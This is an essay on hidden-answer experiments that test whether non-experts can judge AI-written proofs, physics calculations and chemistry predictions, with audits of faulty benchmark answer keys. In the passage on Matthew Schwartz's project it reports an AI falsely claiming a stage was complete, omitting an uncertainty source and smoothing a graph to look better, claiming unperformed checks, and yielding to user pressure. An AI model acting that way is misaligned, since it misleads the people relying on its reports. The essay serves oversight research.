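In the missing experiment, each participant would be a research mathematician from a distant field, such as someone who studies lattices judging the proof about the heat equation. The participant would first spend half an hour on the problem, and the researchers would replace anyone who already knew the result or could see how to prove it. The participant would then receive one AI-written proof and have four hours to decide whether it was complete and correct, apart from flaws a specialist could easily repair.

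The hidden answer would be First Proof's decision on whether the submission passed. That decision depends mostly on the mathematics, because the organisers told referees to rate a correct and comprehensible proof no lower than "minor revisions", however poor its citations. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* still gave the top system's result as six or seven out of ten, because some answers fell near the boundary between passing and failing. Researchers could report borderline proofs separately.

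The experiment needs four sets of verdicts on the same proofs:

- **Participants alone**, with access to a library and a search engine that gives no AI-written answers.
- **Participants with a model**, which they can question about any step and ask to find cited papers.
- **The model alone**, which reads the proof and accepts or rejects it.
- **New specialists** in the problem's field, who have the same four hours and do not see the human proof.

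Suppose participants are right 60% of the time alone and 72% with the model, while the new specialists are right 90% of the time. The gap recovered is (72 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 40%. But if the model alone is right 75% of the time, the participants would have done better by copying its verdicts.

The original referees cannot provide the specialists' score, because the editors based their decisions on the referees' recommendations, so close agreement was almost guaranteed. In Jiang and colleagues' table of verdicts for the second batch, 99 of the referees' 100 recommendations fall on the same side of the pass line as the final decision.

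#### Scoring the reasons

A participant can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, such as clumsy notation. Participants who reject a proof should therefore name the first step they think fails, and someone with the referee reports should check whether the referees found the same fault. If the referees didn't raise the objection, a specialist should assess it, because they may have missed something.

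Researchers should also count false acceptances separately from false rejections, because a participant who rejected every proof would catch all the bad ones but gain no new mathematics. Researchers could let participants abstain, and give one point for a correct verdict, minus one for a wrong verdict and zero for none, much as in First Proof's third batch.

#### Choosing the proofs

The 39 second-batch submissions, of which 17 passed and 22 failed, could supply material for the test, but many would be too easy to judge. In at least five of the failures, the system stated that its solution was only partial, so a participant could reject them without doing any mathematics. The coin problem should also be left out, because nobody has a complete answer to compare submissions with. That leaves 30 proofs, 16 of which passed.

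Even these would reward participants for knowing which problems models can solve rather than for checking proofs. The systems tended to succeed or fail together on a problem. A participant who accepted every proof on the six problems that at least one system had solved, and rejected every proof on the other three, would be right on 27 of the 30 (90%) without reading any of them. Knowing the systems' styles would also help, because the Princeton harness produced most of the failed proofs on the six solved problems.

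A better set would contain correct and incorrect proofs of the same problem from the same system. Researchers could get these by running one system several times on each new problem. The main expense would be refereeing the proofs, since generating them is cheap (GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts in the third batch cost $36 in total). Four attempts at each of ten problems would make 40 proofs, about as many as the referees graded in June. The main comparison could use only problems with both passing and failing proofs, so it would make sense to choose a system that solves about half of the problems it tries.

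If three participants judged each of the 40 proofs alone and another three judged it with a model, the experiment would need 240 verdicts and up to 960 hours of reading. At the $100 an hour that GPQA's experts earned, the reading would cost up to about $96,000, not counting pay for the referees and the new specialists.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) links to the human solutions, the AI solutions and the referee reports, so a model with web access could now look up the verdicts. Participants could instead judge proofs from the next batch, which is due in January 2027. They could do this while the referees are at work or shortly afterwards, provided the organisers held back the reports until the participants had finished.

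#### Choosing the model and how to question it

Participants should get help from a different model than the one that wrote the proof, because that model may repeat its own mistakes. In a study by Jiang and colleagues, AI agents reviewed their own intermediate results and rejected 3 of 831. A separate AI verifier then examined 206 of the accepted results, not chosen at random, and rejected 20. A different reviewer therefore helps, but its verdict should not be treated as expert judgment. *QEDBench* (2026) reports that when models grade university-level proofs by the usual methods, their grades correlate poorly with experts' grades.

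Participants could begin with ordinary chat, then ask the model to list every claim the conclusion depends on and mark each one as proved, cited or merely asserted. They would then concentrate on the cited and asserted claims, opening each cited source and testing the claims on simple cases. This would focus their attention on the places where the referees found most of the serious faults, rather than on the routine algebra.

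Another candidate is the method in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which runs several independent checks of a proof and rejects the proof if any check reports an error. Suppose each check has a 40% chance of finding a real fault and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm on a correct proof. If the checks' mistakes are independent, five checks will catch 92% of bad proofs (1 − 0.6⁵) but also reject 41% of good ones (1 − 0.9⁵). A participant could improve on this by examining each reported error and dismissing the false alarms. The experiment would measure whether someone from another field can do that reliably.

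In one variation, half of the participants could receive the statement that the problem's author wrote in advance, which would show how much of the difficulty lies in knowing where to look. For the heat equation, the statement explains that the usual methods fail because one term in the equation is too irregular, so a reader would know to check how a submission handles that term. If this hint helped much more than the model did, the model would be failing to point participants to the step that matters, even if it could explain that step well when asked.

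## Physics: unpublished calculations and faulty answer keys

Many physics calculations end in a number, so researchers can score a reply without the referees that a proof needs. This works only if the experts' number is correct. In 2026, two groups of physicists rechecked AI replies that had been marked wrong and found that the answer key or the grading was often at fault.

### Turning a calculation into a question

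Chandra and colleagues asked specialists to supply the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval, which came out in October 2026. Some contributors used an unpublished calculation from their research notes. More often, they changed the parameters of a calculation in one of their own recent papers. The contributor can then get the new answer by adapting existing code, while anyone else has to find the paper, reconstruct the calculation and modify it. Supervisors often set exercises like this for new graduate students.

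Zhu and colleagues also created some of the 71 research-style challenges in CritPt (2025) by changing the parameters of published results. Others require applying a known method to a new system or supplying an intermediate step that a published paper left out.

Physics answers are often formulas, and one formula can take many equivalent forms. To avoid comparing formulas, Chandra and colleagues supplied values for the quantities involved and asked for the resulting number. For example, one contributor had asked for the rate at which axions, hypothetical low-mass particles, turn into photons inside a solid. The final version of the question gives the axion's speed, two possible masses and some properties of the solid, and the answer is two rates. The team also supplied some values that a calculation did not need, which makes it harder to infer the method from the values given.

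A drawback of asking for a number is that, unlike most formulas, it doesn't show which conventions its author used. After the tests, the team found that two problems had left a convention unspecified, and it accepted the alternative conventions the AI systems had chosen.

### The black-string problem

One TheoPhysEval problem concerns a black string, which is a black hole stretched out along an extra direction. The problem belongs to an area of gravity research that overlaps with string theory, the field once proposed as a stand-in for alignment research. The string sits in a curved, four-dimensional spacetime that ends at two membranes, called branes, each tilted 18 degrees from the vertical. The task is to find the "Page time".

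In models like this one, physicists measure how strongly two parts of a system are entangled by finding the surface with the smallest area that meets certain conditions. This model has two candidate surfaces. One passes through the interior of the black string, from a "defect" on one side of the horizon to its counterpart on the other, and its area grows with time. The other runs from the defect to a brane, and its area stays the same. The entanglement grows until the two areas are equal, which happens at the Page time, and then levels off.

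Chandra and colleagues expected a solver to go through four steps:

1. **Find the earlier paper.** It solves a similar problem in five dimensions. The question is only a sentence or two long and doesn't mention the paper, but most readers would need it to understand the terms.
2. **Rewrite the equations for four dimensions.** This is straightforward but easy to get slightly wrong.
3. **Solve them on a computer.** The equations have no exact solution and misbehave at the ends of the surface. The solver approximates the solution near those points, then uses a method called shooting: guess a starting value, follow the equation to the other end, see how far it misses, and adjust the guess.
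4. **Compare the areas.** The solver finds the time at which they are equal and states it in the units the question specifies.

Suvrat Raju, who had worked on the earlier paper, needed about a day to adapt the original calculation. The team estimates that before modern AI agents, the few other experts with the right background would have needed several days.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved the problem, but three weaker systems failed. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the earlier paper's formulas without converting them from five dimensions to four. Without web access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash calculated the lengths of curves instead of the areas of surfaces. Each mistake produces a number that looks as plausible as the right one. A chemist could catch either mistake by asking what each formula measures and how many dimensions it assumes, then comparing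 the reply with the question, but knowing to ask is harder than making the comparison.

### Scores with and without the web

Chandra and colleagues ran five AI agents on all 50 problems twice, once with web search and once without. The agents could write and run programs in both runs.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without it | Cost per problem, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 49 (98%) | 46 (92%) | $2.33 |
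| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 46 (92%) | 46 (92%) | $4.81 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 34 (68%) | 31 (62%) | $1.90 |
| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** | 27 (54%) | 25 (50%) | $0.75 |
| **GLM 5.3** | 21 (42%) | 26 (52%) | About $1.80, on a subscription |

Each agent attempted each problem only once under each condition, so a gap of two or three problems means little. Losing web search made little difference overall, even though many problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Disconnecting a model from the web therefore doesn't hide the published calculation behind a question, and only the changed parameters keep the answer hidden.

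The team could not rule out leaks. Some contributors had used AI tools while solving their own problems, so a provider may have had the material before the test. But a few leaked problems could hardly explain scores this high, especially since models from two companies did about equally well. The problems and solutions are now online, so anyone who reuses them should change the parameters again. Changing the brane angle, for example, would give a new Page time with little work, although future models may have learned the method from the published solution.

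The contributors rechecked several more problems that Astra appeared to have failed and found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. The one problem it still failed was to find a differential equation that would reproduce a plotted curve. The intended equation includes fractional derivatives and a time delay, which stretch the usual meaning of "differential equation", and other equations may also fit the curve.

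The corrections were probably right, but correcting the key this way would be risky in a hidden-answer test. The test is meant to measure whether people accept wrong answers from a model, and here experts changed the key after a model disagreed with it. It would be safer for an expert to redo the calculation before seeing the model's reply.

### The CritPt audit

When CritPt came out in September 2025, the best model scored 5.7% without tools and 12.6% with web search and code execution. Zhu and colleagues concluded that models were far from reliably solving research problems, and Epoch AI also attributed the very low scores to the difficulty of the challenges. The highest score on the original version is still only 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*.

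Authors and coordinators usually revised each question at least three times, researchers in related areas then reviewed it, and other physicists checked the derivations. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found serious problems in CritPt and five other sets of physics questions. The team, mostly physicists at Yale, had enough specialists to review 56 of CritPt's 70 secret-answer challenges. The reviewers could not see the official answers, so they had to solve the challenges themselves.

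| How GPT-5.6 Sol was scored | Challenges | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| **Official answers and grading** | 70 | 32.3% |
| **Auditors' answers and grading, original wording** | 56 | 82.6% |
| **Auditors' answers and grading, after repairs** | 54 | 87.5% |

Repairs to the questions account for only about 5 points of the increase. The reviewers found faults in 21 of the 56 challenges, repaired 19 and dropped two. One faulty challenge asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without specifying whether its interaction strengths multiplied Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Physicists use both conventions, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four.

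The other 50 points came before anyone had changed a question. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of this to evaluation, which could mean wrong official answers or a grading program that rejected correct replies. They cannot tell which, because the answers are secret and the server doesn't show which replies it marked wrong. They did see bad grading in PHYBench, another of the six sets, where the grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

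Two other differences between the tests could have contributed. One is that the audit left out 14 challenges, which may have been unusually hard. Their omission can explain at most about 8 points. A score of 32.3% on all 70 challenges is about 22.6 correct answers, and even if all of those were among the 56 audited challenges, the official score on the 56 would have been only about 40%.

Tools could also have helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis ran it without a harness, while the auditors ran it with tools in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But the auditors gave Gemini 3.1 Pro no tools, and its score still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%. Leaving out challenges could have raised that score to at most 23%, so new answers, grading and repairs made a large difference even without tools.

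The auditors' answers could also be wrong. Only one reviewer handled each CritPt challenge, and reviewers could use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves. A reviewer who relied on a model might have repeated its mistake. On four of the other sets, two reviewers independently judged 196 replies that had been marked wrong and disagreed about the cause in 56 cases (29%). In 22 of these, one reviewer blamed the model and the other blamed the question or the grading.

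A separate audit had a similar result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test on a corrected version of CritPt. According to Ansari and colleagues, Anthropic's experts had corrected 31 problem statements, and Fable 5.1 scored 88.4%. The CritPt team has since released its own revised version.

### How a wrong key distorts an experiment

If a share e of the answers in a key are wrong, and correct replies never match them, someone who answers every question correctly will score 1 − e. For example, if 20% of the key is wrong, that person will score 80%.

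For this calculation, e should include only the questions on which a correct answer is marked wrong. Ansari and colleagues found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of solids and similar materials. If all 30 faults had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, even a perfect answerer could have scored at most 40%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61% before any corrections, so many of the faults cannot have lowered its score.

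A wrong key can also make good judgment look like gullibility. Suppose 20 of a key's 100 answers are wrong, and a model is right on 90% of the questions the key gets right and 90% of those it gets wrong. A participant with perfect judgment accepts the model's 90 correct replies and rejects its 10 wrong ones. Under the key's grading, though, the participant rightly accepted 72 replies and was fooled by the other 18.

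Errors in the answer key don't change the gap recovered if they are spread evenly across the questions and nobody's replies match them, because every group's score then shrinks by the same proportion. But experts may make the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key, which could change the gap recovered.

Suppose that participants answer 20% of 100 questions correctly alone and 80% with the model. If the key is wrong on 20 questions, their scores fall to 16% and 64%. Experts answer 90% of the other 80 questions correctly. On the 20 faulty ones, they are right half the time and give the key's wrong answer the other half. Their score is 72 + 10 = 82%, the same as their true accuracy. The gap recovered appears to be (64 − 16) ÷ (82 − 16) = 73%, but it is actually (80 − 20) ÷ (82 − 20) = 97%.

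The experts' mistakes do further harm if researchers use these scores to improve the elicitation method, as Bowman and colleagues proposed. Participants would learn to distrust correct replies, and the methods that best reproduced those mistakes would look the most successful.

An answer key can contain many more errors than its maintainers expect. Epoch AI had cautiously estimated that 10% of its FrontierMath problems contained errors, but its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them.

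### Checking a key

Researchers could catch most of these problems before an experiment with a procedure like this:

1. **Complete the question.** A specialist who did not write it lists every convention and assumption they had to supply. The author adds these to the question and sets an error margin for the answer.
2. **Derive the answer again.** A second expert solves the problem without seeing the author's answer or any AI reply, preferably by another method. If both experts rely on the same misprinted formula, they will agree on the same wrong number.
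3. **Try simple checks.** These include the sign, the units and special cases where the answer is obvious. One question about starlight in Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions, had −√2 as the official value of a ratio that cannot be negative. The author had made an arithmetic slip, and the correct value was 2 − √2.
4. **Compare the key with AI replies.** If several strong models agree with each other but not with the key, an expert should look at the question again. Experts should also recheck a random sample of the questions on which the models match the key. Otherwise they will find correct replies that counted as wrong, but not wrong replies that counted as correct.
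5. **Settle disputes.** A third expert reads the competing derivations without knowing who or what produced them, and has to identify the step where one goes wrong. If that expert cannot settle the matter, the researchers drop the question.
6. **Freeze the key.** This happens before the first participant starts. If an error comes to light later, the researchers rescore everyone and report the results under both keys.

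The experts should not use the model that participants will question. If an expert copies one of its mistakes into the answer key, participants who believe the mistake will be marked correct.

The second derivation is the main expense. A typical TheoPhysEval problem takes a leading specialist up to about a day. At $100 an hour, the rate for GPQA's experts, solving all 50 again would cost up to about $40,000. If each derivation has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and two wrong answers never match, the two experts will disagree on 19% of the problems (1 − 0.9²), so about ten would go to a third expert.

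### Secrecy makes errors harder to find

Zhu and colleagues keep 70 of their answers secret so that no model can train on them. Their grading server accepts only complete sets of 70 replies, allows each account ten submissions a day and returns only the total score. These rules make it hard to extract the answers, but also hard for outsiders such as Ansari and colleagues to find mistakes. Ansari's group asked for the unpublished solutions to 400 PHYBench questions and did not get them.

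While a public ranking has to keep its answers secret for as long as people use it, an experiment with participants has to do so only until the last participant has finished. The researchers can then publish the whole key and let anyone look for errors. They can commit to it beforehand by posting an encrypted copy, as First Proof did.

If a key has to stay secret longer, researchers could show it to a few auditors under a confidentiality agreement, or retire a random sample of questions and publish their answers. If they published 20 of 70 answers and six turned out to be wrong, the best estimate of the full key's error rate would be 30%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, but even 15% would mean the key needs more work.

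### What an expert noticed

A good answer key shows whether participants reached the right answer, but not what they had to notice along the way. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, described this in detail after supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in December 2025. He gave it only typed instructions and did not edit its files or show it any of his own calculations.

The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. The usual approximations fail at one point in its distribution, and the task was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz was confident he could do this without AI. Claude produced a professional-looking 20-page draft in three days, but getting the calculation and the paper right took about two weeks in all.

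A careful person from another field could have caught some of the mistakes without knowing any particle physics. Claude said it had finished the first stage after completing only 7 of the stage's 14 tasks, and some formulas in the draft differed from those in Claude's notes.

Other mistakes were much harder to see:

- **The central formula was wrong.** Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it, and all the later results depended on it. It looked so natural that Schwartz missed it at first, then spent hours confirming the problem. After a short instruction to derive one part again, Claude fixed it.
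- **A graph looked better than it should have.** Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band based on three standard sources of error. Claude left one out because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve. The result looked like what a physicist would hope to see.
- **Claude did not know which checks to run.** Schwartz had to name the standard ones, each of which revealed errors. Claude could do each check in about five minutes once asked, but a non-expert would not have known what to ask for.
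- **Other models missed some of the same errors.** Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check the work, and they caught many mistakes. In a few cases, though, all three models overlooked the same missing terms. A participant who trusted their agreement would have accepted the result.

Asking Claude to check again often helped, because it tended to stop after finding one error. But it sometimes claimed to have verified things it had not checked, and under sustained pressure it tended to give the answer Schwartz seemed to want. This is especially dangerous for non-experts, who may wrongly suspect an error and press the model until it changes a correct answer.

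Schwartz's account covers one project, with no non-expert for comparison, and newer models are much more reliable. A participant could catch some of their remaining mistakes by rereading the question. On one TheoPhysEval problem, Opus 5.5 used the starting conditions from a cited paper instead of those in the question. On a Humanity's Last Exam problem, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. Ansari and colleagues also describe a CritPt challenge on which GPT-5.6 Sol left out the complex phase of some parameters, which can reverse the sign of the result. Somebody from another field would probably not know that the phase mattered.

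An experiment could measure how often this lack of knowledge leads people to the wrong result. Physicists from other fields would supervise a model under Schwartz's rules as it did a calculation that a specialist had finished but not published. The researchers would score both the central formula and the final number, to see whether participants who got a wrong result had missed an early error or introduced one later by pressing the model.

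## Chemistry: predicting measurements made but not released

The hidden answer in chemistry is often a measurement, such as the yield of a new reaction. A chemist who doubts it usually has to run the reaction again, whereas a mathematician can go through the proof and a physicist can redo the calculation. The measurement also has an error bar and holds only for the conditions in one laboratory, such as the solvent, the temperature, the age of the catalyst, and perhaps the stirring speed, some of which a short question will leave out.

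Participants also learn less from reading the model's reasoning. A wrong calculation contains a wrong step that somebody may find, but a chemical prediction can rest on sound principles and still fail, because two effects oppose each other and nobody can tell from theory which is larger. So participants have to judge whether the outcome is predictable at all, as well as whether the argument makes sense.

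### Blind prediction challenges

The best-known test of prediction methods on withheld measurements is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which has taken place every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about protein structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. The organisers release each protein's sequence of amino acids, teams submit predicted shapes by a deadline, and independent assessors compare these with the measured shapes. One of the main scores averages the percentages of amino acids predicted to within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100. Assessors regard scores above roughly 90 as comparable to experiment, because measured structures of the same protein also differ slightly.

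The SAMPL challenges do the same for smaller molecules. Before the organisers release the measurements, entrants predict quantities such as how strongly a molecule binds to a ring-shaped host or how it divides between water and an oily solvent.

The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC) has run blind tests of crystal structure prediction since 1999, according to its *CSP Blind Tests*. Entrants start from a flat diagram of a molecule and predict how copies of it pack together in three dimensions. This is difficult because molecules can bend and many packings have almost the same energy.

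The seventh test began in October 2020 with seven targets, according to ECA News' *7th Crystal Structure Prediction Blind Test brings new challenges for computational chemists* (2020). CCDC's *The 7th CSP Blind Test* explains that laboratories had already determined the target structures but not yet published them. The organisers withheld the structures until entrants had submitted their predictions. To score a prediction, software lays a cluster of molecules from the predicted crystal over one from the measured crystal and checks whether they line up within a set tolerance.

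The results came out in two parts in 2024. In the first, on generating structures, many groups reproduced the crystals of a small agrochemical, but few succeeded with the more complex targets. CCDC's *Overcoming Pharmaceutical and Other Materials Issues Before They Exist* reports that each compound had over 1,000 candidate structures. The second part, *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction*, covers a separate exercise in which groups ranked shared sets of candidates by stability. Detailed quantum-mechanical calculations mostly agreed with experiment to within their expected errors.

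One target, a flexible drug candidate, shows how a measured answer can mislead. Many molecules can form more than one kind of crystal, and a laboratory finds only the kinds that its conditions produce. For this molecule, the quantum-mechanical methods consistently ranked the known crystals as noticeably less stable than the best predicted one. A more stable crystal can probably form, but nobody has made it yet. Anyone who predicted that crystal would get no credit, even though the measurement was correct. A question should therefore ask which crystal the laboratory found under stated conditions, rather than which one is most stable.

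Blind challenges compare specialists' methods, so they don't show whether an outsider can tell which prediction to believe. Researchers could adapt the ranking exercise to test this by giving participants from another field the list of candidates and an AI model, then asking them to name a structure that the laboratory observed. With hundreds of candidates and only a few correct ones, guessing would rarely succeed.

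They could also vary how easy the answer is to check. CCDC's *Conclusions of the 7th Crystal Structure Prediction Blind Test* describes a challenge in which entrants received the molecular diagram and a poor-quality X-ray pattern from a powder of the crystal. A program can calculate the pattern that any proposed structure would produce, so a participant given the measured pattern could compare the two without knowing much crystallography. Without the measured pattern, the participant would have to rely on the model's account of why a structure is stable.

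### SciPredict

Few predictions in chemistry can be checked as strictly as a crystal structure. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range, with 405 questions about the outcomes of experiments in biology, chemistry and physics. The team drew the questions only from papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025, which they took to be later than the models' training data. Because the results were already public, they also turned off web search.

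For each question, a specialist chose a paper that reported a real experiment rather than a simulation. The specialist described the set-up and the measurements, wrote a question about the result, and listed background facts that might help. Other specialists reviewed the question in two rounds. The set took 7,380 hours of expert time and cost $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per question. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, 32% ask for a written answer, and 28% ask for a number.

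A separate group of human experts, three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered the same questions. These are the scores without the background facts:

| | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human experts** | 9% | 23% | 26% | 20% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 26% | 24% | 26% | 25% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 16% | 25% | 26% | 23% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 19% | 21% | 22% | 21% |

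These models are about a year old, and the best current ones may do better. The human score in chemistry, 8.8%, is more surprising. If chemistry had the same mix of question formats as the whole set, someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and left the rest blank would score 10% or slightly more.

Many of the chemistry results may have been impossible to predict. The human experts seem to have thought so, rating the questions an average of only 2.5 out of 5 for how feasible they were to answer without doing the experiment. But some of the experts may also have been working outside their speciality. Sehwag and colleagues say they matched people to subfields closely, yet their list of specialities for the organic chemistry questions includes zoology.

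Some questions may have been harder still because their descriptions left out experimental conditions. One chemistry question is about how fast hydrogen peroxide breaks down over three copper catalysts at 0 °C and 36 °C, as measured by the rise in pressure. The description covers a different experiment in detail, in which the researchers heated a tiny droplet to 250 °C, but leaves out how much peroxide or catalyst went into the pressure experiment. According to the answer key, the peroxide at first broke down more slowly at 0 °C with one of the catalysts than with none. A chemist would have had trouble predicting that from the information given.

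#### Confidence and feasibility

Experts and models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and also rated how feasible the prediction was. Experts were right about 5% of the time when they thought a question impossible to answer without the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it very feasible. They must have rated fairly few questions very feasible, because if these had made up more than a quarter of the total, the experts' overall score would have been above 20%.

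The models' accuracy was about 20% whatever confidence rating they gave. In chemistry, Gemini 3 Pro's average confidence rating was 4.4, compared with 2.6 for the human experts, but it got only about one question in four right. A participant who asked one of these models how sure it was would have learned almost nothing about whether its answer was right.

The models scored higher on the questions that the human experts considered feasible. Some of their answers were therefore worth trusting, but it took an expert to identify them. A hidden-answer experiment could give half the participants the experts' feasibility ratings. If those participants were much better at deciding which answers to accept, researchers would know that judging which results could be predicted was a large part of the problem.

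An expert's confidence can come from an earlier, similar measurement. One physics question concerned a ratio measured in collisions between gold nuclei. The expert answered 0.4, called the prediction very feasible and cited an earlier run of the same experiment that had given about 0.4. Participants could do the same by asking the model whether anybody has measured something similar and then opening the source.

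Participants might also ask the model to set out the relevant chemistry before it predicts. This lowered accuracy for most models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in chemistry fell from 24% to 17%, although Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did no worse overall. Background facts written by experts raised accuracy by about 3 points on average. A non-chemist can't easily tell a useful list of facts from a misleading one, so it seems worth testing whether asking the model for background helps before recommending it.

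### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty of new measurements by asking about established chemistry, but those answers can be wrong too. In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used human experts and its own AI tools to audit the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

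One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only about five atoms, so a chemist who named a natural element would have been marked wrong. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and may not behave like a noble gas, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases don't count it.

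FutureHouse blamed the way the questions were collected. Writers had to submit questions that leading models got wrong, which tends to raise the share of faulty questions. Reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who made the benchmark, responded in a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam*. They report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The subset's figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. They argue that such disagreement is normal for questions this difficult. They have also started HLE-Rolling, a version of the benchmark that they can keep updating.

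Much of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore seems to come from how many objections it takes to reject an answer. The makers' stricter rule is defensible for a public ranking, but a hidden-answer experiment should use FutureHouse's looser one and drop any question to which a competent chemist objects, because losing a few good questions does less harm than teaching participants to distrust correct replies.

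### How noise limits the score

Researchers have to estimate how much an unpublished measurement would change if somebody repeated it, then choose a tolerance based on that estimate. They can't look up the right answer in an earlier paper, and an expert can't find an error by repeating a derivation.

Sehwag and colleagues had experts set an accepted range for each numerical answer. If a paper gave no error bar, the range was usually about 10% either way. For one question, about a drift in the output of an optical device, any answer from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels counts as correct. A chemistry question about how quickly charge rearranges in a light-absorbing electrode has the answer 0.0022 ± 0.002 seconds, so any value from 0.0002 to 0.0042 seconds counts, a 21-fold range. Someone who knew only that the process takes a few thousandths of a second would have a good chance of getting it right. An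 average score over such questions therefore depends partly on how errors were reported in the original papers.

Reaction yields are a simpler example. Suppose a laboratory makes the ester isoamyl acetate under 60 sets of conditions and withholds the yields, which are the amounts of product as a percentage of the most that could form. The yields are spread evenly between 30% and 90%. When the chemists repeat a reaction, its yield varies with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

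Now imagine a predictor who knows the exact long-run average yield for every set of conditions. Nobody could do better without foreseeing random variation. If the key gives the average of n runs, the variation follows a normal distribution and the tolerance is t points either way, this predictor's expected score is

2Φ(t√n ÷ 4) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With one run and a tolerance of 5 points, this is 2Φ(1.25) − 1, or 79%. The other 21% of the best possible predictions would count as wrong.

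| Tolerance | Highest expected score, one run | Highest expected score, average of four runs | Score for always answering 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **±2 points** | 38% | 68% | 7% |
| **±5 points** | 79% | 99% | 17% |
| **±10 points** | 99% | Over 99% | 33% |

A tolerance of 5 points with four runs gives the largest gap between the score for a lazy guess and the highest possible score. Widening the tolerance to 10 points would save the laboratory three-quarters of its work but double the reward for guessing.

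A good prediction can also score higher than a repeat of the experiment. If the answer key records one run of each reaction and accepts answers within 5 points, a chemist who ran each reaction again would score only 62%, because both measurements vary. A model that scored 70% would therefore not necessarily have seen the answers.

Noise also affects questions about which of two sets of conditions gives more product. If their average yields differ by 3 points, single runs will put them in the wrong order about 30% of the time. Researchers should ask only about pairs whose yields differ by much more than the noise. For quantities that range over several powers of ten, such as solubilities and reaction rates, it makes more sense to set the tolerance as a ratio, such as within a factor of two of the measured value.

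#### What to use instead of the experts' score

The usual formula for the gap recovered divides by the difference between expert and unaided accuracy, so it can give absurd results when experts can't predict the outcome either. If participants scored 7% alone and 20% with a model, and experts scored 8.8%, as they did on SciPredict's chemistry questions, the gap recovered would be over 700%. The people who made the measurement know the answer from the experiment, not from an ability to predict it.

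Researchers could use the highest expected score instead of the experts' score. With the four-run key and the 5-point tolerance, that score is 99%. If participants correctly predict 20% of the ester yields on their own and 50% with a model, they have recovered (50 − 20) ÷ (99 − 20), or 38%, of the possible improvement.

But repeats in one laboratory don't capture differences between laboratories. Another laboratory might use slightly wetter alcohol or a different flask and get consistently lower yields. If such differences have a standard deviation of 6 points and the question doesn't mention their causes, the total uncertainty in the four-run key is √(6² + 4²/4), or about 6.3 points, and the highest expected score falls from 99% to 57%. The same participants would then have recovered (50 − 20) ÷ (57 − 20), or 81%, of what anyone could know from the question, even though their method had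 seemed to leave most of the knowledge in the model.

A second laboratory could repeat about ten of the reactions using only the written question as instructions. If its yields differed from the first laboratory's by much more than the variation between repeats, the researchers would need to add conditions to the question or widen the tolerance.

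## Keeping the answers from the model

An unpublished proof, calculation or measurement stops working as a hidden answer once it reaches the model. Contamination occurs when the answer, or a strong hint of it, reaches the model by any route before or during the test. This can happen years in advance, when a developer collects training text, or at the last minute, when somebody words the question carelessly.

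### Answers in the training data

If a result was published before a model's knowledge cutoff, the model may have memorised it. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested GPT-4o for this by giving it the name of an economic statistic and a date, and asking for the value. For some dates before its cutoff of October 2023, the model gave the exact level of the S&P 500 share index and unemployment rates correct to a tenth of a percentage point. They found no such recall for later dates.

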